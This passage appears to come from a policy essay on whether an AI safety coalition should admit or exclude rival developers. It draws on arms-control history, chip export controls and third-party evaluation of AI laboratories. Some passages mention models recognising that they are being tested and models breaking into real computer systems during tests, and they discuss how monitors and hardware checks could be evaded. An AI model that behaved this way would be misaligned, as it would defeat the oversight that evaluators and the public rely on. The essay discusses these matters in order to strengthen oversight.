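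The IEEE told its journal editors to stop using Huawei employees as reviewers because unpublished papers might count as restricted technology. Huawei's engineers could still submit papers and help write standards. Many Chinese scientists objected anyway, and Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from two editorial boards. The IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, a few days after it became public, saying the Commerce Department had clarified that the law allowed Huawei employees to review papers.

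The protests may have made the IEEE seek an answer sooner, but the legal clarification let it readmit the reviewers without changing its rules for Huawei. Keeping the restriction would have been a serious risk. China has enough engineers and a large enough market to support its own journals and standards, and the IEEE, which needs members everywhere, would have lost much of its value if Chinese engineers had left.

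Huawei's engineers kept attending standards meetings, but lawyers at American companies worried that explaining a technology in front of them could count as an illegal export. Some American engineers therefore said less or stayed away, which left Huawei with more influence over the standards. In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share certain technology with Huawei without a licence when helping to develop a standard. In 2022 it extended the permission to other companies on its Entity List.

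The United States gave up fairly little by loosening the rule for everyone. Individual licences would have left each American company waiting for an answer, and Huawei would have kept its advantage in the meantime. The United States also withheld what Huawei most needed, having tightened the restrictions on its chip supply just a month earlier. An AI coalition could likewise invite a prospective rival to help design safety tests while refusing to sell it chips, as long as the discussions did not reveal how to build better models.

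### A landmine ban without the United States

The organisers of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines refused to loosen the ban for the most powerful country in the talks. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains that earlier United Nations negotiations had produced only modest limits, because every state had to agree and the main users of mines would not. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in 14 months to sign a complete ban. Small and medium-sized states worked on the treaty with campaign groups, outside the usual UN process.

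The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997 and asked for exceptions. It wanted to continue using mines in South Korea and to keep the anti-personnel mines that stop an enemy from removing its anti-tank mines. It also wanted to delay some obligations for nine years and to be free to withdraw from the treaty during a war. The conference could decide by a two-thirds vote, so the Americans had no veto. They failed to win enough support and dropped their proposals.

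If the treaty had made an exception for Korea, it would have been hard to refuse one to other countries with a dangerous border. The organisers could have limited the exception to Korea, but it would have been difficult to persuade poorer armies to accept a ban that let the richest one keep its mines. The treaty therefore allows no reservations (opt-outs from particular obligations). It was signed by 122 countries in December 1997 and took effect in March 1999.

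The United States stayed outside but changed its conduct several times.

| Year | American policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Bans exports |
| 1998 | Aims to join the treaty by 2006 if it can find alternatives |
| 2004 | Drops the aim of joining, but plans to give up mines that stay active indefinitely |
| 2014 | Limits use to the defence of South Korea |
| 2020 | Allows mines that switch themselves off to be used anywhere |
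| 2022 | Restores the limit to South Korea |
| 2024 | Decides to send mines to Ukraine |

Between the Gulf War of 1991 and the decision to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, the only known American use of these mines was a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States also cut its stockpile from more than 10 million mines to about 3 million. The treaty explains only part of this restraint, since the American export ban came five years before it and American forces often had other weapons that served them better. The 2014 policy is stronger evidence of the treaty's influence, because the government said it was aligning its conduct outside Korea with the treaty. But later presidents could reverse that policy without having to leave a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that the decision to supply Ukraine led mine survivors to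 protest at a meeting of the treaty's members.

### Use, stockpiles and withdrawals

The treaty has affected its members most. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift, and 32 of them have cleared every known minefield on their territory. Countries outside the treaty still have tens of millions of mines, and Russia has the largest stockpile.

Global Rift's claim that the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years is too generous to some of them. Russia used mines in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan laid large numbers along their border in 2001–02. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) reports extensive use by Russia and Myanmar, two of the 31 countries then outside the treaty.

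Mines and other explosives left over from wars killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest number since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) links the rise to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. Casualty counts are a poor measure of whether countries still obey the rule, because people may step on mines that soldiers laid decades ago.

Withdrawals are a more direct sign of trouble. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty. They cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (UN News, 2025). The last withdrawal took effect in February 2026, leaving 162 members. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty while it fights, but the treaty has no provision for suspension. A member that gives notice of withdrawal during a war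 also remains bound until the war ends.

An exception for countries facing invasion might have kept all five as members. But they could then have laid mines while still belonging to the treaty, and other governments could have claimed the same exception whenever they felt threatened. The organisers refused exceptions, which kept the rule clear for the remaining 162 members but lost the countries under most pressure to break it. The five left openly, with six months' notice, which is better for the treaty than secret cheating.

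A similar loss could be much more serious for an AI coalition, since Poland's mines mainly endanger people in and near Poland.

### When outsiders follow a rule they have not signed

The landmine treaty influenced American policy most when the United States had little use for mines. A country that hasn't signed a treaty will still hold back from using a forbidden weapon if the support it would lose matters more to it than the weapon does. If an invasion makes the weapon valuable enough, the same criticism will not stop it. An AI company with a comfortable lead might similarly follow an eight-week testing rule that it had refused to sign, then abandon the rule when a competitor caught up. The coalition would then lose its influence as the race became more dangerous.

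Members can make the rule harder to ignore if the outsider needs them. The landmine treaty forbids its members to help anyone else use mines, so American commanders cannot rely on British or Canadian troops to lay or transport them. Governments in an AI coalition could refuse to buy untested models and require hospitals and banks to do the same. W3C had much less leverage over the browser makers. Its members could vote against them, but most website owners cared more about whether their pages worked in the browsers people had.

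Strict rules have an advantage because customers and journalists can easily tell when someone breaks them. If every company must test for eight weeks, a buyer can ask for the dates, whereas a rule with exceptions requires the buyer to judge whether each exception is justified. But pressure from customers and journalists works mainly on models that companies sell. A developer that uses a dangerous model only inside its own laboratory has no customers who can refuse to buy it, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

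## Making a member keep its promises

A company that joins a coalition but carries on as before makes nobody safer. In the earlier worked example, the risk of catastrophe was 9% with the actor inside and about 19% if it built a rival project outside. The 9% holds only if the new member keeps the rules. If it secretly ran the same reckless project from inside, that project's 12% risk would combine with the coalition's 9% for a total of about 20%. The coalition would have weakened its rules and ended up slightly worse off than if it had faced an open rival.

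Even a modest chance of cheating weakens the case for accommodation. If the new member has a 30% chance of cheating, the risk with it inside is about 12%. Accommodation is then safer only if the actor, once excluded, would have more than a 52% chance of building a rival project, instead of 28%.

A member that doesn't cheat in secret may still leave the coalition once it has learned what it needs, or wait until it is stronger and make new demands.

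### A secret breach: Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and record who joins. Before the convention took effect in March 1975, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that hid a huge weapons programme. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later said that more than 60,000 people had worked in the programme.

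In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and a formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its laboratories, defected to Britain in October 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

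Excluding the Soviet Union would probably not have made its programme much smaller. The West would also have lost little by excluding it, since the United States had already renounced its own germ weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. Exclusion might have kept Western governments more suspicious. But Soviet membership later gave them grounds for complaint, and in 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit some sites, although its military laboratories stayed closed. The convention's main fault was that a country could sign it and cheat at almost no risk. Under the compliance constraint from the nuclear cases, even a severe penalty has little effect on a member that expects to escape detection.

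Detecting a breach may not be enough, because the other members also have to act on it. NIPP (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront its partners over breaches because it wants to protect the negotiations. The Soviet case gives this some support. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States at first raised the matter with Moscow in private, while they wanted its cooperation on many other issues.

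### Learning and leaving: A. Q. Khan

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands created URENCO in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with centrifuges. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work at a Dutch engineering firm, a URENCO subcontractor. In late 1974 he spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge. Dutch officials became suspicious, and in October 1975 his employer moved him away from centrifuge work. That December he went to Pakistan and did not return. He had copied centrifuge designs and knew which companies sold the parts.

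Pakistan gave A. Q. Khan his own enrichment laboratory in 1976 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. His network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but he won his appeal because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

In this case exclusion would clearly have been better. URENCO could have found another translator, and Pakistan's other route to a bomb was closing, since France was about to withdraw from the reprocessing plant. Pakistan never belonged to URENCO, so the episode is more a warning about access than about membership. AI laboratories are more exposed than URENCO was, because a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, fit on a few hard drives, and a researcher can remember an important training method.

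### Returning with new demands: Japan and the naval treaties

In February 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The limit was 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure but accepted 60%, partly because the other two promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

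At the London talks of 1930 Japan asked for 70% again, this time for other types of warship. It got about 60% in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. By 1934 it wanted overall equality. The other powers refused, and on 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice that the 1922 treaty required. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and within a year Japan had begun the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as large as the treaty would have allowed.

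Accommodation probably still did better than exclusion. An unrestrained race might have exhausted Japan, whose navy was taking about a third of the government's budget in 1921, but the American Congress did not want to pay for one either. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, though other arming continued. Japan also left the treaties openly, with a long warning. The United States had made poor use of the treaty years before that, since Congress did not authorise a navy of the full permitted size until March 1934. A coalition that expects a member to return with new demands should keep enough strength of its own to refuse them.

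### Why inspections can be dangerous

States have seldom accepted inspections, the obvious remedy for secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that an inspection may show the other side where to attack a state or how weak it is, as well as whether it is cheating. A workable agreement has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

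Their model sets a minimum for monitoring. Suppose a member is considering a secret project that costs *k* per period and succeeds in that period with probability *p*. Success would be worth *G* more to the member than being caught and punished. If the project has not yet succeeded, monitors catch it with probability *m*. The agreement is worth *S* more to the two sides together than having no agreement, and *S* is therefore the most that the other side can offer as a reward. Leaving out the small discount for delay, a deal can hold if

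[*p* + *m*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. A project that succeeds also ends the reward, because the member will want to use its new power openly. If *S* is 50, *G* is 200, *k* is 2 and *p* is 10%, monitors must catch at least 29% of unfinished projects in each period. If *p* is 20%, they must catch 70%. If inspections that catch 70% would also expose the member to attack, and safe inspections would catch only half, no deal is possible, even though both sides would gain from one. If inspections didn't expose the member to attack, some level of monitoring would always be enough, no matter how tempting it was to cheat.

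The naval treaties avoided the problem because they needed no inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft and armies were harder to count, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and former conscripts could return to service. France insisted on inspections of both. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were so low that inspectors would have shown France how little Britain's promise of protection was worth.

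Iraq shows how badly the other side can misread a refusal. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Iraqi meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

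The two superpowers worked around this problem in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors less access. At a Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

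Coe and Vaynman chose arms races from different periods and with different kinds of weapon, and together these account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This is good evidence that the problem is common, but it doesn't show how often the problem was decisive, since governments that refuse inspections may also want to keep building.

### What a laboratory has to hide

Large data centres, like battleships, take a long time to build. They also use enormous amounts of power, so outsiders can estimate a company's computing capacity without being let in. A rule that limits capacity may therefore need few inspections. A rule that requires eight weeks of testing needs many more, because outsiders can't tell what a company is running on its chips. An inspector who can tell may also see how the company trains its models, which is what competitors would most like to know. Faster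 AI progress makes this worse, because if a secret project can succeed sooner, *p* rises and the monitoring has to be more intrusive.

Controls built into chips might serve the same purpose as the missile sensor, reporting that a company kept a rule but not revealing its model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how states could guard such controls against tampering. For instance, each bloc could supply one of two security processors in a device, which would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also take apart about one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheat had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Someone who wants to smuggle out a powerful model might need to compromise only a single device, and the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Sampling is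 therefore much better at catching a large secret training project than a theft like Khan's.

Until such chips exist, laboratories have to rely on people. An independent monitor could see everything and tell the other members only whether the company had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the problem in principle, but only if both sides trust the monitor to report breaches and keep secrets. Iraq had good reason to doubt that monitors would keep its secrets.

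### The White House accord

The main agreement among American AI companies has much weaker checks. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

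The original two-page text had no dates. In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. By the same day they "will aim to" hold the board committee's first review, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

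The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding. By itself, it does little to meet the compliance constraint. A breach could still embarrass the signatories and make legislation more likely, and the accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. But those pressures only work if someone finds the breach, which depends largely on what the auditors can see.

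### What outsiders have been able to establish

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst dangers. A model may cause harm while staff use it internally, the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the historical cases also suggest that cheating is hardest to see from outside.

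In September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading companies give evaluators lasting, employee-like access, with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News reported that he committed Anthropic to this immediately and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. A month later Anthropic gave such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. Under the new terms Anthropic cannot block publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

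METR's work shows how much access matters, because a team that reads only a company's own account can find gaps in the argument but can't easily find what the company left out or never noticed. For a review published on 20 October, METR's team had only Anthropic's internal risk report to go on, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Material missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence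 suggested.

METR learned more once it had better access. From August to October it saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

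The public could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Britain had a similar reason for keeping inspectors away from its stores. The redactions matter less to a coalition than to the public if the other members trust METR. But the evaluators then become a risk, since anyone with an employee's access could do what Khan did.

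Preparing to share records with an outsider can also uncover problems that a company has missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes that case and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious.

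Most of this evidence comes from a company that volunteered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI, but a prospective rival that joined reluctantly might cooperate far less. Evaluators also need to be independent of the company. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better. A coalition could collect a fee from every member and choose the evaluators itself.

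### Releasing benefits in stages

A coalition can make cheating and leaving less attractive by releasing the benefits of membership gradually. Suppose the fifth company joins for three stages, after which a law will bind every developer. Each stage costs it 12 in delayed sales. The coalition offers benefits worth 60 in total and releases part each time the company passes a check. Once the company has learned something from the first stage, it can gain 15 by leaving at any time before the law takes effect.

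The company is better off leaving after the first stage if the 15 is more than the remaining benefits, minus the remaining costs, plus anything it forfeits by leaving. The table shows three ways of dividing the same 60.

| Benefits at the three stages | Value of staying to the end, after stage 1 | Value of staying to the end, after stage 2 | When the company leaves | Deposit that would keep it in |
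|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 10, 10 | −4 | −2 | After stage 1 | More than 19 |
| 20, 20, 20 | 16 | 8 | After stage 2 | More than 7 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 26 | 18 | It stays | None |

Giving the company most of its benefits at the start is the worst choice, because it then has little left to gain by staying. Equal payments only postpone its departure. Rising payments keep it in without a deposit, but they leave it 2 worse off after the first stage, so it has to trust the coalition to pay the rest. North Korea had the same worry about the reactors it had been promised, and American delays made that worry worse. The coalition could place the later benefits with a third party, which would release them when the evaluators report that the company has passed.

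Rising payments also help when the checks are unreliable. Suppose the last check misses half of all breaches. A company that skips the final tests saves 12 and still has an even chance of being paid. With equal payments, it can expect 10 by cheating and 8 by complying. With rising payments, it can expect 15 by cheating and 18 by complying.

The order of the benefits matters as well as their size, because a coalition can take some of them back. A schedule for the fifth company might look like this:

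| Stage | What the company does | What evaluators check | What it then receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one new model for eight weeks and admits evaluators | Test dates, and the results on the model itself | Rented computing power, which the coalition can cut off |
| 2 | Applies the same rules to models that only its staff use | Internal records and interviews | Shared testing tools |
| 3 | Keeps the rules for a further year | Everything above, with unannounced visits | Safety research that could also speed up its work |

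A company that leaves would lose its deposit and its computing power. It should also have to give notice, as Japan did, and keep the evaluators on site until the notice expires. Two years would be far too long for AI, where a lead may be only six months, but even two months would give the others time to prepare. The agreement should treat shutting out the evaluators as leaving, since a member that plans to break the rules openly has a reason to do that first.

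No payment timetable will keep an actor in the coalition if it has enough to gain by leaving. If leaving were worth 100 to the company instead of 15, even the rising payments would need to be backed by a deposit of more than 82, which is more than the coalition is offering. The company is unlikely to pay that much, but if it refuses, the coalition learns before sharing any research that the company might leave.

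## Excluding an actor so that the danger falls

If no acceptable deal would hold, the coalition has to go ahead without the actor. Going ahead lowers the danger when three conditions are met:

1. Exclusion slows the outsider's project.
2. The coalition spends the time it gains on safety.
3. The outsider does not become more reckless or more secretive in response.

### How a lead grows and disappears

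Suppose the coalition could build a powerful system in 18 months and the excluded actor could build one in 24. The coalition can spend the six-month difference on extra safety work and still finish first. If it also persuades a government to block the actor's chip purchases, and the actor then needs 30 months instead of 24, the coalition has 12 months for that work.

However, being shut out could alarm the actor's investors or government so much that they double its budget. Because some steps have to follow others, this might shorten the project by only a fifth, but that would be enough to bring 30 months back to 24 and leave the coalition with no gain.

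| What happens | Outsider's path (months) | Coalition's path (months) | Time for safety work (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion without denial | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Denial, and no response | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Denial, and doubled spending cuts the path by a fifth | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Denial, and doubled spending cuts the path by two-fifths | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Denial, and the outsider drops five months of its own tests | 25 | 18 | 7 |
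| Denial, and the coalition loses three months without the outsider's help | 30 | 21 | 9 |

If denial lengthens the path by a fraction *d* and the response shortens it by a fraction *r*, the coalition gains time only when

(1 + *d*)(1 − *r*) > 1

If denial adds a quarter to the time an actor needs, a response that saves a fifth of that longer time cancels the delay. Denial that doubled the time would still cause some delay unless the response saved at least half. Weak denial is therefore a poor choice against an actor that can easily raise more money, since it provokes the response without causing much delay.

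In the fifth row the coalition still gains a month, but the outsider's system arrives untested, so the total danger may well have risen.

Denial that drives an outsider's project into secrecy can lengthen the coalition's lead without giving it more time it can safely use, because the coalition can't tell how long the lead is. If the coalition needs 18 months to finish and doesn't know whether the outsider needs 24 or 30, it can safely spend only six more months on extra safety work. If it spends 12 and the outsider needs only 24, the outsider finishes six months before it.

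The coalition directly controls only the second condition, but it may find that one hard to meet too. Four companies that have shut out a fifth are still competing with one another, and any of them could use a 12-month lead to build something more powerful. They would have to agree beforehand how to use the extra months.

### Two Chinese projects that followed an exclusion

The International Space Station belongs to the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries. Estimates of its cost usually run from $100 billion to $150 billion. Chinese officials said in 2007 that they would like to join, but American policy was against it. In 2011 Congress made the policy law by forbidding NASA to spend money on bilateral work with China unless Congress specifically approved. China launched a small test laboratory, Tiangong-1, that September, and finished a permanent station,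 also called Tiangong, in late 2022. Outside estimates put the permanent station's cost at around $8 billion. It has about a quarter of the mass of the international one.

The timing of Tiangong doesn't fit very well with the common claim that it proves exclusion backfires. China's leaders approved a crewed space programme in 1992, with a space station as its third and last step. The American law came 19 years later, only five months before the first test laboratory flew. Exclusion may have made the Chinese effort larger. As a member of the partnership, China might have contributed a module or two, as Japan and Europe did, and put off building its own station.

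It is just as hard to say how much exclusion slowed China down. China's station became permanently crewed more than 21 years after the partners' station did, but China also started much later and spent far less. The exclusion was also incomplete, because Russia sold China spacecraft technology in the 1990s while itself a partner in the international station.

Europe let China join Galileo, its alternative to America's GPS, and then sidelined it. China joined in 2003 and pledged €200 million, but it never had access to the encrypted signal meant for governments. In 2007 a plan for private companies to share the cost collapsed. The European Union took over with €3.4 billion of public money, and its rules for awarding the contracts left Chinese companies with almost nothing to bid for.

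In April 2007 China launched the first satellite in a new generation of its own system, BeiDou, which used frequencies that overlapped with those Europe wanted for Galileo's encrypted signal. BeiDou was serving the Asia-Pacific region by the end of 2012, four years before Galileo offered its first services, and the whole world by 2020. The usual estimate of its cost is $10 billion.

Here too, the rival project predated the exclusion. China had approved BeiDou in 1994 and launched two satellites in 2000, and its armed forces were unlikely to rely on a signal that Europeans could switch off. Being sidelined probably removed any reason China had to stop at a regional system. Europe's main mistake was arguably to admit China first and exclude it later. As a partner, China had learned how Galileo worked, and it bought Swiss atomic clocks for its early satellites. By the time Europe shut it out,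 Europe had less left to withhold, and China no longer had a stake in Galileo's success. A coalition is better off not admitting a member it expects to want out in five years.

### A rival that changed the coalition's timetable

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public effort, mainly American and British, to read all human DNA by 2005 for $3 billion. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would do it in three years for about $300 million. He suggested that the public project sequence the mouse genome instead. Celera planned to sell access to its data and patent some genes, whereas the public laboratories released their data daily, free to anyone.

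The public project turned him down and sped up. Within days, the Wellcome Trust, the British charity behind much of the work, roughly doubled its funding. That autumn the project moved its finishing date up to 2003 and added a rough draft as an earlier goal. In March 1999 it moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000. Talks about pooling the data failed at the end of 1999 because Celera wanted to restrict commercial use for several years. After an American official brokered a truce, the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. The public project finished in April 2003.

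How much of the hurry Celera caused is still in dispute. Some of the public project's leaders had proposed a quick rough version as early as 1994. Both sides also depended on a new sequencing machine sold by Celera's parent company. But the Wellcome Trust's money and the new dates came so soon after Venter's announcement that the rivalry must have caused much of it.

The public scientists released their data freely, including to Celera, which used it in its own draft. Scientists argued for years about whether Celera's method would have worked without that data. The free release made it harder for Celera to charge for the same information, and within two years the company was turning to drug development. An AI coalition could hardly copy this, because publishing its research would reduce a rival's profits but also give the rival what it needed to build. The coalition also could not count on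 fixing hasty work later, as the genome scientists did when they spent three more years finishing their rough draft.

### American controls on AI chips

Export controls on AI chips are a much stronger form of denial than anything in these three cases, because so few companies can supply what China lacks. One Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, one Taiwanese company makes most of the best chips, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. All of them are in the United States or countries friendly to it. This position would allow a much steadier policy than the United States has had.

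| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blocks sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | Adds weaker chips that the American company Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Creates a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration then declines to enforce |
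| April–July 2025 | Stops sales of Nvidia's H20, a reduced chip for the Chinese market, then allows them again |
| December 2025 | Announces that Nvidia may sell China the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricts chip shipments to overseas data centres that Chinese companies could use |

The last change closed a long-standing gap through which Chinese companies had been training models on chips in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that shipments of advanced chips to those two countries, and to Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, now need an American licence unless an American company runs the data centre. Overseas centres that already supply Chinese companies with a lot of computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The same rule formally ended the licensing system of January 2025. While that system was officially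 in place but not enforced, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies were using.

Legal sales to China also stopped, at least for a time. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the third quarter and then ended the shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $30,000 a chip, that would be some 80,000 chips.

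### What China can build without American chips

That number of chips would be about enough to equip one of China's largest AI data centres. Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips, runs a site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. If the site were filled with the chips Huawei was selling at the time, it would hold 105,000 Huawei 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

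The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so Horinger could have about 3% to 12% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Comparing the largest sites also exaggerates the gap between the countries, since China may spread its chips more thinly. Parrack (2026) puts US AI computing power at nine times China's in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven times China's in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

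Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are so much weaker that their combined computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the upper end of the estimate. Memory limits Huawei's production most. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

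Horinger is weaker evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency than it looks. Nearly all its chips are 910Cs, and a teardown of that model found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

Developers can't easily overcome these limits by spending more, which matters for the first condition. Huawei's newest chip might cost $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, but the B300 does 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar. A Chinese developer that doubled its budget in response to the controls would get about 60% of the calculation its original budget could have bought from Nvidia. For work that depends mostly on moving data in and out of memory, the two chips may offer equal value.

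### From chips to models

Running a finished model is often that kind of work, and Chinese chips have made the most progress there. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, serves its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei chips and released the software it uses to do so in December 2026. Training a new model is harder. In June, Feng's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with it, although developers had used Huawei chips for the later stage of refining a model.

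DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). That is half the number of these chips that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2026, and it would give DeepSeek about as much computing power as Horinger.

The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Most estimates compare leading American models with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind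 on cyber*, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills.

The gap may be wider than it looks. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Wang's estimate for Chinese laboratories, six to nine months, is also at the higher end. All these figures compare released models, so they leave out any that the leading laboratories have not yet released.

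Even a nine-month lead is short for a country with seven to nine times its rival's computing power. A follower can read published research, train on the answers of leading models and rent chips abroad, and it doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. In terms of the earlier example, the controls have lengthened China's path to a great many chips by years, but its path to a given model by only months.

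### Whether the controls bought time or sped up self-sufficiency

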